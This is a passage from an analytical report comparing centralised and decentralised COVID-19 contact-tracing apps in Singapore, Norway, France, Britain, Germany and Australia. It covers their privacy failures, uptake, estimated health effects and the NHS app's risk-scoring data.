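Activists whom Chandran (2021) interviewed for the Thomson Reuters Foundation warned that a government could still change its mind about such limits. Singapore's government did not, according to Shanmugam (2022), who stated in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data for Criminal* that the police had not used the data in any investigation since the first request. The health ministry stopped all uploads on 26 April 2022, according to MOH's *TraceTogether Data* (2023). By 1 February 2024 the government had deleted the remaining data and dismantled the servers, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). SafeEntry was a separate system for checking in at shops, offices and other venues.

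The one exception to the deletion was the data from the murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely because lawyers may challenge the conviction or sentence many years later. In 2021 Balakrishnan had told Parliament that data used in an investigation would be deleted once the court proceedings were over. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) points out that about 10 million visitors also had to use the two systems, and calls for an audit, without which the public has only the government's word that the deletion was complete.

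A decentralised app would have prevented most of this, mainly because the police could not have connected the identifiers on a phone to names. The lack of a central list of contacts matters less, since Balakrishnan said that the police could get TraceTogether data only by requiring someone to hand over a phone or token, which they could do under either design. The identifiers on a TraceTogether phone were encrypted, but the government could connect them to names. *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)* (2021) explains that once a user left the programme and the server erased their registration, nobody could decrypt the identifiers they had left on other people's devices. A decentralised app has no such registration. Bob's phone holds codes that no authority can turn into a name, so the police would usually need Alice's phone as well to show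 that the two had met.

Australia relied on law sooner than Singapore did. ETHOS notes that Australia made it a crime to use contact-tracing data for any non-health purpose, a stricter rule than Singapore's, which let the police use the data to investigate serious offences. Australia's app, COVIDSafe, also used a central server, so its users depended on that law. When opposition members in Singapore raised the Australian model, Tan replied that every country was different and that Singapore's approach to policing had kept it safe. They disagreed about how much weight to give to solving crimes, which no protocol can settle, since a protocol can only determine whether a later government can reopen the question using data that already exists.

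### Excessive collection in Norway and France

Norway's first app, Smittestopp, collected far more than TraceTogether. It recorded GPS positions as well as Bluetooth contacts, and it uploaded both to a central store every 20 minutes for all users, ill or not. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021), a study from the University of Oslo, shows that the app needed little of this data. The store kept positions for 30 days, although only the last 14 were relevant to tracing. Phones recorded other users up to ten metres away, even though a close contact was defined as someone within two metres. The health institute tested the warning function in only three municipalities while collecting data from users in the other 353. In three weeks it gathered 9 billion GPS positions that it did not use, because it had not yet built the system to anonymise and analyse them.

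Function creep had also begun in the app's official documents. The government's regulation gave the app two purposes, tracing contacts and monitoring the spread of the virus. The health institute added research as a third in its impact assessment, which it finished three days before the launch, but did not tell users. Users could not accept contact tracing without also accepting the other two purposes.

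In June 2020 the Norwegian Data Protection Authority gave notice that it would temporarily ban the processing of personal data through Smittestopp, the country's contact tracing app. *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020), a press release republished by the European Data Protection Board, gives the authority's reasons. It held that "the legality of Smittestopp hinges on its public benefit", and that the Norwegian Institute of Public Health had not shown enough benefit to justify such an intrusion. Only about 14% of people aged 16 or over were using the app, and there were so few infections that nobody could tell whether the alerts were reaching the right people. The authority did not object to tracing apps in general.

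The institute stopped collecting data and promised to delete what it had. It reported almost 600,000 active users (NIPH, 2020). Its director-general, Camilla Stoltenberg, disagreed with the regulator and warned that Norway would be less prepared for new outbreaks. As an example of what central data could offer, she cited early analyses showing that people had been keeping less distance from each other since about 10 May.

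Neither the regulator nor the Oslo study reports that anyone misused the location data, so the harm was the exposure itself. Either a decentralised app or an ordinary centralised one would have prevented it. BlueTrace and ROBERT, which are both centralised, collected no location data and uploaded contacts only after a diagnosis, and the Oslo study suggests much the same remedy for Smittestopp's proximity data. Smittestopp is therefore strong evidence against collecting data in case it proves useful, and weaker evidence against matching contacts on a server. The app's own regulation authorised the use of location data, but general data protection law stopped it two months after the launch.

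France's StopCovid, which used the ROBERT protocol, was closer to the designs the researchers had argued over in April 2020. The French regulator, CNIL, repeated in its *Deliberation N° 2020-056 from 25 May 2020 delivering an opinion* (2020) that it would accept such a system only if the government had enough information to establish that it was useful.

After the launch, the researcher Gaëtan Leurent found that the app uploaded many contacts that were irrelevant to the spread of the virus. University of Montpellier's *Fact Check* gives the government's explanation. A phone changed its identifier every 15 minutes, so a contact of 12 minutes under one identifier and 5 under the next would look like two short contacts. Only the server could recognise them as a single contact of 17 minutes, long enough to matter. Leurent replied that the phone could filter the data in fairly simple ways.

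The regulator inspected the app in June and found that it largely complied with data protection law, but on 20 July it gave the health ministry formal notice to correct several faults. The ministry's press release, *StopCovid* (ministère des Solidarités et de la Santé, 2020), lists them. All users had to move to a version that filtered contacts before uploading them. The ministry also had to tell users that Inria received data, complete its contract with Inria and its impact assessment, and correct the app's use of reCAPTCHA, which blocked automated traffic but also read information from the phone. The regulator closed the case on 7 September.

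By then people had downloaded StopCovid more than 2.4 million times, but the excess contacts came only from users who reported a diagnosis, and the published findings include no report of harm to them. A decentralised app would not have uploaded their contacts. The reCAPTCHA fault was not specific to centralised apps, since developers could add the same tool to an app of either design.

### Manual tracing as a baseline

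Contact-tracing apps usually worked alongside human tracers, who wrote down names, phone numbers and who had met whom. The fair comparison for a central server is therefore with the contact records the state collected anyway. Norwegian law, for instance, already required people with an infectious disease to name their close contacts.

Manual records were often less secure than the apps. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Traçage la CNIL donne son feu vert pour StopCovid mais attend mieux* reports that the French regulator inspected the national tracing operation and found that officials had sent data between a local health insurance fund and a regional health agency without secure messaging. It also found that copies were sometimes scattered, which made them hard to delete on time. According to the same article, the regulator approved the StopCovid app but demanded improvements in manual tracing.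 The regulator also issued a formal notice to one regional agency, according to IAPP's *CNIL issues opinion on COVID-19 efforts*.

Other records led to worse harm. Troncoso and colleagues report that authorities had used contact-tracing information collected on paper for purposes other than public health, which led to more surveillance and to stigma. ETHOS reports that leaks of COVID-19 records in China revealed names, addresses and identity numbers, and that people who might have been exposed to the virus were harassed as a result. This is the clearest case of harm to individuals in the evidence, and it came from named records rather than Bluetooth identifiers. Replacing a centralised app with a decentralised one would not have protected anyone whose name was already in a tracer's file. It would only have avoided adding a second record that included strangers the patient could not have named.

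### What decentralised apps exposed

A decentralised app limits what its health authority can learn, but not what the rest of the phone sends. *GDPR in the Wake of COVID Spread*, a blog post by the email provider Runbox, relays a finding from Trinity College Dublin that GAEN worked on Android phones only if they sent Google information about the owner and their location. This account is second-hand, and "location" could mean anything from satellite coordinates to the rough area that an internet address reveals. If the finding is right, it potentially affected everyone who used a GAEN app on Android. GAEN apps were downloaded at least 90 million times across all phones. The post describes data being sent to Google, not misused, and the data did not include a list of the people the owner had met. A centralised app would not have needed GAEN, but it would have run on the same phones, and moving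 the matching to a server would not have stopped Google's software from sending data to Google.

Connecting an app to a health service could also weaken its users' anonymity. Norway's second Smittestopp, launched in December 2020, used GAEN. To send a warning, a patient had to log in with their national identity number and collect a token from the national register of infectious diseases. The Oslo study found that only the Danish, Estonian and Norwegian apps required this kind of login, while other European apps used a one-time code. The register already held the diagnosis, so the state learned little about the patient's health, but users who sent a warning were no longer anonymous to the system. Norway also dropped the regulation that had governed the first app and relied on users' consent. The Oslo study considers this a mistake, because a law would have required public debate about what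 the app was for.

Troncoso and colleagues describe a similar problem across borders. Countries calculated risk differently, so an app's server sometimes had to publish extra information with a patient's keys for another country's formula to work. An attacker could use that information to narrow down who the patient was.

Vaudenay is also concerned that the police could use a phone's stored identifiers against its owner. *Privacy versus Public Health* (White and van Basshuysen, 2021) quotes his example in which a Bluetooth sensor records an identifier during a burglary, and the police inspect suspects' phones over the next two weeks to find the one that sent it. Under a centralised design, anyone with the server's key could identify the sender without searching any phones. The example is hypothetical, unlike the police request in Singapore.

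### Whether a central server carries less risk overall

White and van Basshuysen, two philosophers at Leibniz University Hannover, used such weaknesses to argue that a centralised app may be the more ethical choice. Their first argument is that warnings would arrive sooner if users could report symptoms straight away. Apps at the time sent warnings only after a positive test, but people can pass on the virus before they have symptoms. One model they cite suggests that a half-day delay can decide whether an epidemic is brought under control.

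Reports of symptoms would produce many false alarms. A server with permanent pseudonyms could detect these by following the reporter's contacts over time. If few or no contacts later fell ill, the report was probably wrong, and the server could release the contacts from quarantine early. A decentralised server holds only the identifiers of people who have reported an infection, so it cannot determine whether those people had met one another.

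They then turn to privacy, borrowing a distinction from safety engineering. An inherently safe building uses fireproof materials, whereas a less safe one relies on sprinklers, which may fail. Supporters of decentralised apps, in their reading, claim to have built with fireproof materials. White and van Basshuysen reply that a neighbour with the right equipment can still identify patients, so both designs have something to burn. They therefore compare them with a standard formula from risk analysis:

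risk = probability of a breach × severity of the breach

They think privacy breaches are less likely under the centralised design. Any user of a decentralised app could in principle identify patients, while abuse of a central server would probably require a malicious authority that stored extra information when people registered. They do not firmly rank the two designs by the severity of a breach. Exposing a whole network of contacts looks worse than identifying one patient, but they cite a survey in which respondents worried more about the weaknesses of a decentralised app. They also argue that people should accept more privacy risk from a system that is more likely to protect public health, other things being equal. A decentralised app would therefore have to be clearly much safer to make up for its weaker effect on the epidemic, and they conclude that it is not.

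Evidence from France partly supports them. StopCovid used pseudonyms, as they recommend, and a regulator got the app's faults corrected within seven weeks. Manual tracing in France also suggests that they are right to take seriously the risk of patients being identified. By 25 June 2020, 42% of patients who named contacts had refused to be identified to at least one of them, and 21% had refused to be identified to any. These patients were willing to help the authorities but still wanted to hide their illness from people they knew.

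Their estimate of probability is weaker. In Singapore, the police could get the data without malice or extra information, because the server routinely registered identities and an ordinary police power gave them access. (White and van Basshuysen list Singapore among the countries that switched to a decentralised design, but its health ministry was still accepting uploads a year after they published.) Pseudonyms would have made the police's task harder, though Troncoso and colleagues had warned that contact graphs are easy to re-identify. For decentralised apps, White and van Basshuysen infer a high probability of attack from the number of people who could carry one out. That number measures only opportunity, and they cite no actual attacks.

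Risk is probability multiplied by severity, so a higher probability alone does not show that a design is riskier. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 10,000 patients using a decentralised app has a 1% chance that a neighbour will identify them. On average, 100 people would be exposed. Suppose also that a central server with records on a million people has a 0.1% chance of a breach that exposes them all. That breach is ten times less likely, but the average number of people exposed is 1,000. The centralised app would still be less risky if being identified as infected were more than ten times as bad as having one's contacts revealed. White and van Basshuysen would need to defend a judgement like this about severity, and they leave it open.

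The health benefit of a central server is also uncertain. It depends on letting people report symptoms without a test, and advocates of this design acknowledge that apps did not then allow this. Without that feature, a government that runs a central server takes on the privacy risk but loses the main advantage they claim for it. Singapore's government reported that average tracing time fell from four days to less than one and a half with its existing system. But it credited both TraceTogether and its other digital tools, so the figure does not show how much of the improvement came from matching on a server.

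Troncoso and colleagues also deny that privacy and health can be weighed separately. They argue that an app needs volunteers, so misuse of its data reduces its health benefit, and that a scandal in one country can put people off in others. This is plausible, but the events in Singapore do not establish it, because many people joined after the disclosure. White and van Basshuysen accept that a central server needs legal limits, independent courts and agencies able to audit it, which are the sprinklers in their comparison. But these safeguards may not be in place when an app launches, an objection that relies less on public opinion. France had a regulator at work before StopCovid was released. Singapore passed its law almost 11 months after launching TraceTogether, by which time the police had already asked for the data.

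## Adoption and health effects under each design

The DP-3T team expected privacy to make an app more effective because more people would install one they trusted. If they were right, decentralised apps should have attracted more users than centralised ones and, all else being equal, prevented more infections. Other conditions were rarely equal, so this section considers uptake, stated preferences and health effects separately.

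### How many people used each app

Download counts overstate use, because people delete apps or switch off Bluetooth. Estimates of active users can also differ for the same app. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) reported at least 16.5 million regular users in England and Wales in late 2020. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) put the number at about 13.5 million in December 2020, after an update had prevented missing and duplicated data from distorting the count. Between 71% and 88% of those users had contact tracing switched on.

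Ellmann, Maryschok and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The German COVID-19 Digital Contact Tracing App* that about 60% of the app's downloads were in active use. The Australian and Japanese figures below come from Bannister-Tyrrell, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness of digital*, and the French and Norwegian figures come from those countries' health authorities. Percentages are shares of the whole population unless the table gives another group.

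| App | Design | Downloads or registrations | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS COVID-19, England and Wales | Decentralised | 21 million devices by early 2021 (36%) | 13.5 to 16.5 million in late 2020 (23–28%) |
| Corona-Warn-App, Germany | Decentralised | 44.6 million by April 2022 (54%) | About 27 million (32%) |
| COCOA, Japan | Decentralised | 20.8% by March 2021 | – |
| COVIDSafe, Australia | Centralised | 7 million by September 2020 (27%) | 27–38% of adults in a 2020 survey |
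| StopCovid, France | Centralised | 2.4 million by September 2020 (4%) | – |
| Smittestopp (first version), Norway | Centralised | – | Almost 600,000 in June 2020 (14% of people aged 16 or over) |

The British and German apps, both decentralised, had the most downloads relative to population, and France's centralised app had the fewest. But Japan's decentralised app had done no better after nine months than Australia's centralised app had after five. Australia's figure of seven million is about 27% of its population, although Bannister-Tyrrell and colleagues give the share as roughly 20%. Singapore does not fit the comparison because its government at first made TraceTogether voluntary but later required it in many settings, so high uptake there is weak evidence of what people would have chosen.

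The table cannot isolate the effect of the design, because the countries also differed in other ways that affected uptake. One such influence in Britain was a requirement, introduced in spring 2021, that visitors to some public venues leave their contact details, which they could conveniently do by scanning a code with the app. By early July, active users had risen from about 23% of the population to 31%, or 18 million people, although the app still matched contacts in the same way. The number then fell to 14.6 million by late September, after a surge of notifications that became known as the "pingdemic".

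Trust in government mattered too. In a Japanese survey that Bannister-Tyrrell and colleagues summarise, about 20% of people with high trust in the government used a tracing app, compared with about 15% of those with low trust. The figures in the table also come from different dates, Norway's from June 2020, when the country had few infections, and Germany's from just after its worst month for cases. By the end of 2021 the German government had also spent an estimated €13.7 million on press work for its app.

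### Asking people which design they would install

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can vary the description of an app while keeping everything else the same. But they measure only what people say they would do.

For *Decentralized Is Not Risk-Free* (2020), Li, King and colleagues recruited 208 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. In April and May 2020, each participant compared six hypothetical apps in pairs and then rated their willingness to install each one. Three apps were centralised and three were decentralised. In each group, one app published infected users' approximate locations wherever they went, one published them only for public places, and one collected no locations.

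Participants preferred centralised apps. The odds that someone would be willing to install an app were 1.94 times as high if it was centralised. In the researchers' statistical model, this means about 41% would install a centralised app without location sharing, compared with 27% for a decentralised one. Participants were generally more comfortable with health authorities knowing their identity than with technically skilled strangers working it out.

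However, the descriptions favoured the centralised apps. For the decentralised apps, they listed "tech-savvy users" among the people who could see the identities of nearby patients, but did not explain how hard this would be. They did not mention that someone might break into a central server. The researchers acknowledged both problems and said that their sample was small and possibly unrepresentative.

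Tianshi Li, who led that study, ran a larger experiment later in 2020. In *What Makes People Install a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App?*, Li, Cobb and colleagues (2020) showed 1,963 Americans one app each, since people in most places could only accept or reject a single official app. They independently varied the app's design, use of location, provider and security warning. The share of people who at least somewhat agreed that they would install the app was 58.4% for a decentralised design, 60.1% for a centralised design with anonymised identifiers and 58.4% for a centralised design with real identities. These differences were not statistically significant. People's attitudes to COVID-19, technology and helping others had a far larger effect than any feature of the app.

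Some participants read a security warning that hackers might steal the data, some that other users might identify patients, and some that the operator might use the data for other purposes. Only the last warning significantly reduced willingness to install, from 60.1% without a warning to 55.3%. This is some evidence that function creep puts people off, but the effect was small, and the warning did not significantly change people's willingness to report a positive test or keep the app.

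*Americans’ perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Zhang, Kreps and colleagues, 2020) found that people preferred decentralised storage. In June 2020, 1,883 smartphone owners each read a short news article about a hypothetical app. The researchers varied six features, including the app's developer and expiry date, and only data storage had a significant effect. Decentralised storage raised people's average stated likelihood of downloading the app by 5.4 percentage points. About 44% were likely to download a decentralised app, compared with 39% for a centralised one.

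The article's wording favoured decentralisation. It described data on phones as "better protected" and data on a server as "less protected", although it also mentioned that health authorities could do less with data on phones. Many participants misunderstood the app even with the article in front of them. Thirty-one per cent thought the app would send them the names of infected people, which every version of the article ruled out.

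In Britain, people's choice of app depended more on who ran the server than on whether the app was centralised. Horvath, Banducci and James (2020), in *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, asked 1,504 people in May 2020 to choose between pairs of apps. Participants chose a centralised app run by the National Health Service (NHS) in 56% of the comparisons in which it appeared. They chose a decentralised app in 48%, and a centralised app run by the UK government in 46%. Reading about data breaches beforehand did not change their preference, and people with little trust in the NHS did not clearly favour the decentralised app.

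*Digital Contact Tracing* (2025) describes the results of Zhang's experiment and Li's larger one as conflicting. The wording shown to participants may explain much of the conflict. People preferred decentralised storage after reading that it protected their data better, and central storage after reading that decentralised storage could let strangers identify patients. When Li and her colleagues varied the warnings separately from the design, the preference disappeared. The evidence that people use a more private design more is therefore weak. Even the 5.4-point effect is smaller than the 8-point rise in Britain after the venue rules changed.

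### Why decentralisation did not remove privacy worries

People who chose not to install the decentralised NHS COVID-19 app often gave privacy as a reason. *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Dowthwaite, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,001 people in the UK in December 2020, about three months after the app's release. Of the 264 who had heard of the app but did not intend to install it, 40% said they did not want to be tracked and 27% did not trust the people who had built it. Yet the app's contact tracing did not use location data or give the government a list of whom users had met.

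People had similar worries about COVIDSafe, Australia's centralised app. In a survey of 1,500 Australians, a quarter of those who had refused the app or were undecided cited privacy and data security. Decentralisation did not reassure everyone, but the questions and groups differed too much to say which app caused more concern.

This surprised the DP-3T team, who had worked hard to minimise the data their apps used. Troncoso and colleagues concluded that only experts understood the apps' privacy properties. They added that the heated public debate about centralised and decentralised designs, in which they had played a leading part, may have made the confusion worse. A technical protection can't attract users who don't know about it or don't believe in it. Most people who had installed the British app gave other reasons for doing so, above all helping the NHS and protecting their friends and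 family.

### Infections prevented by the NHS app

The most detailed evidence on health effects comes from the NHS app, which used the Google/Apple system. In its first three months, about 560,000 users tested positive, and 72% of them agreed to let the app warn their contacts. It sent about 1.7 million notifications, an average of 4.4 for each person who agreed, while manual tracers reached 1.8 contacts per case. About 6% of the people the app notified later reported a positive test, compared with 6.9% of close contacts found by manual tracers, so the two methods were reaching people at similar risk.

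Wymant and colleagues estimated in two ways how many infections this prevented. The first was a model of how the app worked:

cases averted = notifications × chance that a notified person was infected × infections prevented per infected person notified

The first two terms give 1.7 million × 6%, or about 102,000 infected people. The third depends on how early the warning arrived and whether the person then stayed at home, which is hard to measure. In one set of British surveys, only 11% of people in quarantine reported following the rules properly, while another source put adherence above 80%. The researchers assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of transmission. Counting later infections in each chain, they estimated 284,000 averted cases. The middle 95% of results ranged from 108,000 to 450,000 as they varied their assumptions.

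The second estimate came from comparing app use and cases across the 338 local authority areas of England and Wales. Areas with more users also tended to be richer and more rural, so the researchers compared neighbouring areas that had similar case numbers before the app's release. Areas with more users had fewer cases afterwards, and the difference implied that the app had averted 594,000 cases (95% confidence interval 317,000 to 914,000). About 1.9 million cases were recorded in the same period.

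The second estimate is too high if people who install a tracing app are also more careful in other ways and the matching did not fully correct for this. The first could be too low because the model leaves out that the app may have made users keep their distance from others to avoid a notification. Wymant and colleagues thought the true number probably lay between the two.

A change to the app during those months makes it more likely that the app prevented infections. On 29 October 2020 an update lowered the level of risk at which the app sent a notification, and the number of notifications per diagnosed user rose 2.9-fold. If the app had no effect and areas with many users had fewer cases only because their residents were careful, the extra notifications should not have widened the gap between areas. But the estimated effect of the app grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, almost in line with the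 notifications. The evidence here comes from the comparison of areas, since the model starts from the number of notifications and was bound to show such an increase.

Kendall and colleagues call the update an unintended experimental element in an otherwise observational study, but it was far from a controlled experiment. It came out just before a national lockdown, and a more infectious variant spread soon afterwards. Under those conditions, areas where people were more careful might have done even better than others regardless of the app.

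Kendall and colleagues extended the model to the app's first full year, when the app sent about 7 million notifications. They estimated that it averted about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000). The ranges are wide mainly because nobody could observe how much people reduced their contacts after a notification. Christophe Fraser, who had been part of PEPP-PT in 2020, co-wrote both studies. The second team included a researcher from the UK Health Security Agency, which had taken over the organisation that developed the app.

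### Evidence from Germany, Switzerland and Belgium

Ellmann and colleagues estimated that the German app prevented 1.41 million infections and 7,200 deaths between June 2020 and April 2022. They calculated how far it reduced R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. A warning requires both people to use the app, so they squared the share of active users. They then multiplied by the share of positive results that users reported and by a factor f, which stands for everything else, such as delays and whether people obeyed a warning. By April 2022 the figures were:

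reduction in R = 0.32² × 0.60 × 0.87 ≈ 5.4%

This calculation estimates infections prevented from uptake, without observing whether the app prevented any. The value of f comes from four earlier studies, mostly hypothetical models, and its confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 1.38. The researchers' interval of 1.38 to 1.48 million infections is therefore much too narrow, and they acknowledge that the modelling is "inherently uncertain".

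The share of contacts covered rises with the square of uptake, so a small difference in uptake could matter. If the 44% and 39% in Zhang's experiment had been real users, the decentralised app would have covered about 27% more contacts (0.44² against 0.39²). Reporting also matters. Ellmann and colleagues calculated that the German app would have prevented 2.41 million infections if users had shared 95% of positive results. They suggest that the app could have shared results automatically, but warn that some people might have stopped using it. A decentralised app could adopt either policy, so the loss came from how the German app asked for consent, not from matching on phones.

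Troncoso and colleagues report that evaluations in Switzerland, the Netherlands and the UK were broadly favourable. The apps' notifications were about as likely as manual tracing to reach someone who was infected. They also arrived sooner for people outside the patient's household and reached contacts the patient had not named. Some of the DP-3T researchers helped produce the Swiss evidence.

*Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium* (2022) reached a much less favourable conclusion. It covers a testing and tracing programme for about 50,000 students in Leuven between October 2021 and January 2022. The app, which used the Google/Apple system, notified only 4.3% of exposed contacts, and conventional tracing detected ten times as many cases. Notifications arrived 1.2 days after a positive test result. Of the people notified, 5.0% were infected, compared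 with 9.8% of people without the app whom tracers had found. The programme had its own tracers for a single student population, so the app was compared with stronger manual tracing than in England, where tracers reached fewer contacts per case whenever infections surged.

### COVIDSafe and the limits on iPhones

Australia's centralised app, COVIDSafe, performed poorly in New South Wales. Bannister-Tyrrell and colleagues summarise a study of 619 people aged 12 or over who had confirmed infections between May and November 2020, of whom 137 had used the app while infectious. The app detected only 15% of the close contacts it should have found (its sensitivity), and only 39% of the people it flagged were close contacts (its positive predictive value). It identified 17 contacts whom manual tracers had missed.

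The low number of extra contacts partly reflects good manual tracing, since the state had few cases and well-resourced tracing teams. But COVIDSafe also had technical faults. It detected too many or too few contacts on different types of phone, and sometimes recorded none while a patient was infectious. Singapore's TraceTogether did even worse in a trial with 18 doctors at a COVID-19 screening centre, described in *Performance of Digital Contact Tracing Tools for COVID-19 Response in Singapore* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2020). Bannister-Tyrrell and colleagues report that its sensitivity was 0%.

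Apple's restrictions on Bluetooth probably explain part of the trouble with centralised apps. A tracing app has to broadcast and listen while the phone is locked, but iPhones limit how ordinary apps can use Bluetooth in the background. Apple offered developers a second interface that worked much better in the background, but Troncoso and colleagues explain that it used Apple's own type of signal, so an iPhone could not use it to exchange identifiers with an Android phone. GAEN avoided the problem because it was part of the operating systems, but health authorities could use it only for decentralised matching.

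In the British field trials, the centralised app had a detection rate of 69% on Android phones and 4% on iPhones, which would average about 37% with equal numbers of each. The Google/Apple version's rate was 99%. The fault was especially damaging in a centralised system because an iPhone user would have uploaded an almost empty list of contacts, leaving the server with hardly anyone to warn.

The first British app's failure therefore partly reflects its limited access to the phone's Bluetooth. With the same access, a centralised app might have detected as many contacts as the decentralised one. Norway's first app, which was also centralised, suggests that matching contacts on a server was not itself the obstacle. Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021), in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, measured its technological tracing efficacy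 at 80%.

Apple and Google's control caused problems for decentralised apps too. The first version of GAEN could not add up a person's exposure over a day. Early Swiss, Spanish, Portuguese and Estonian apps had to work around this, which delayed notifications by up to eight hours. Owners of some older iPhones had to wait six months to use a GAEN app, and some lost interest.

### Whether decentralised apps held too little data

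White and van Basshuysen's argument for a central server implies a different reason for disappointing results: decentralised apps lacked the data to act on reports of symptoms before a test result. The delay in Leuven partly supports this argument. If it is right, even the British app achieved less than one with more data could have.

A lack of data made the apps harder to evaluate. Kendall and colleagues had only anonymous totals, and the Leuven researchers blame GAEN's privacy-centred design for the shortage of evidence about its effectiveness. By contrast, the first Smittestopp, which Norway's data protection authority stopped for collecting too much data, let Elmokashfi and colleagues study millions of contacts between the 12.5% of Norwegian adults who used it. They estimated that at least 11% of the close contacts the app discovered were ones that manual tracers could not have identified.

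People may also have wanted features that decentralised apps usually lacked. In Li's larger experiment, 61% were willing to install an app that uploaded infected users' locations to show where infections were concentrated, compared with 57% for one that collected no locations. Perceived benefits influenced willingness to install more than perceived privacy risks did. An app that holds very little data may therefore reassure some users but lose others because it seems less useful.

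It is much less clear that more data would have prevented more infections. Britain came closest to testing this on the Isle of Wight, where the epidemic improved markedly after the government introduced its first app along with other tracing measures. Kendall and colleagues point out that nobody had the data to separate the app's effect from that of the other measures. Many of the known failures happened before matching began, because people did not install an app or did not report a positive test. In Estonia, some patients could not warn anyone because they had no way to log in and confirm their infection. A central contact record would not have solved these problems.

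The British team also improved their app without such a record. They increased notifications in October 2020 by changing how phones assessed risk, and researchers later learned more about transmission from 7 million contacts the decentralised app had notified.

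## Improving the risk calculation without a central contact record

Every contact-tracing app has to decide which contacts are risky enough for a warning. Health authorities often copied the manual tracers' rule of 15 minutes within two metres, although there was little evidence for that threshold (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2023, *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*). The obvious way to improve the rule was to check which contacts later became infected, but a decentralised design left most of that information on people's phones. An AI developer who wants to improve a model without holding users' conversations has a similar problem.

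### What a central record was for

*High level privacy and security design for NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Levy, 2020), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in May 2020, describes how the first, centralised NHS app would use its data. A user who developed symptoms could upload a log of their encounters, with signal-strength readings taken about every eight seconds. The server would adjust the readings for the type of phone and score each encounter. Epidemiologists would later see how many of the people the server had warned became infected, and adjust the scoring accordingly.

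The server was also meant to catch false reports. The app let users report their own symptoms because waiting for a test could delay isolation by days, but self-reporting was easy to abuse. Levy imagined an attacker who collects identifiers around a hospital with a cheap computer and an antenna, then reports symptoms so that the app tells everyone there to isolate. A server that receives the whole upload can hold back a suspicious batch of warnings for a person to review. It can also correct honest mistakes by releasing contacts from isolation early if few of them fall ill, as White and van Basshuysen later recommended.

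Levy expected the records to help the health service plan its resources and to improve the epidemiological models behind government policy. They would also let the service follow chains of infection further. A phone in a decentralised system can calculate only the risk that other people posed to its owner, whereas a central server can also estimate the risk that an infectious person poses to others and warn the contacts of contacts.

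Levy wrote that the paper did not argue for either model, but every consequence of decentralisation he listed was a loss for the health service. He was right about false reports, which decentralised apps generally dealt with by accepting only confirmed diagnoses, giving up early warnings based on symptoms. They also could not help officials follow up particular contacts, since that requires knowing who the contacts are. Tuning the risk score and studying the epidemic, by contrast, depend on patterns across many people.

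### Seven million contacts from the NHS app

The second NHS app matched contacts on phones, but it still sent enough data to test its own formula. Ferretti and colleagues analysed 7 million contacts whom it had notified between April 2021 and February 2022. The app divided each exposure into windows of up to 30 minutes and scored each window separately:

risk score = proximity score × duration × infectiousness score

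The proximity score was constant within one metre and then fell with the square of the distance. The infectiousness score depended on how long before or after the patient's first symptoms the exposure happened, and could be zero, standard or 2.5 times standard. The researchers scaled the result so that 15 minutes at two metres from a patient of standard infectiousness scored 1. Half an hour within a metre of a highly infectious patient scored the maximum of 20 (4 for proximity × 2 for duration × 2.5 for infectiousness).

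The app notified anyone who had at least one half-hour window with a score above 1.11. A person two metres from a patient of standard infectiousness would pass that threshold in about 17 minutes. Someone who sat three metres from the same patient all day would not have received a notification, because no half-hour could score more than 0.89.

When the app notified a user, it sent the central server a separate packet for each window above the threshold. The packet gave the date, duration and proximity of the exposure, and whether the patient's infectiousness was standard or high. It also included the user's phone model, software version, postcode district and local authority, but no identifier for the user and nothing else about the patient. If the user reported a positive test within 14 days of the exposure, the phone sent the same packets again, marked as followed by a positive test. The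 researchers could then match the two copies to tell which exposures had preceded a positive test. Users reported 240,000 such tests.

The chance that a window led to a reported infection was almost exactly proportional to the score the formula gave it. However, the app based its decision on a person's single riskiest window, and the total duration of exposure predicted reported infections better. The chance of a reported infection from the contact at first rose by 1.1 percentage points for each hour of exposure, then continued to rise more slowly over several days. The median exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but the median for those that led to an infection was six hours. Household contacts made up 6% of all contacts but accounted for 41% of these infections.

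Ferretti and colleagues calculated that tracing only contacts lasting more than an hour would have kept over 80% of the benefit and spared more than half of the people the app notified.

They then tested how well the data could separate contacts who later reported an infection from those who did not. Given one contact of each kind, a prediction based only on duration and the local infection rate would rank the one who later reported an infection higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Machine-learning models with more inputs did hardly any better.

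A central contact record would probably not have raised that score much by itself. The main gap the researchers identified was missing information about context, such as ventilation and immunity, which Bluetooth does not measure under either design. A server that stored its users' identities could have looked up their vaccinations, but only by linking contact data to medical records.

The researchers lacked some information that the first design would have collected. Phones sent nothing about exposures below the threshold, so the researchers could not check directly whether the app was missing risky contacts. They thought such exposures were unlikely to be a major driver of the epidemic. They also had to count anyone notified twice as two people. The phones could have done the matching themselves and still sent packets when an exposure to a diagnosed user scored below the threshold.

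### Were the packets really unlinked?

About half of the people in the study had more than one window above the threshold. To add up each person's exposure, the researchers had to regroup packets that the app had sent separately. They used the status packet that every phone sent daily, which included the same four details about the phone and area and showed whether the user had received a notification that day. When only one notified person had a particular combination of details, such as a certain phone model and software version in a certain postcode district, the researchers assumed that all of that day's matching packets came from that person. They discarded packets that could have come from several people, which left 60% of the total.

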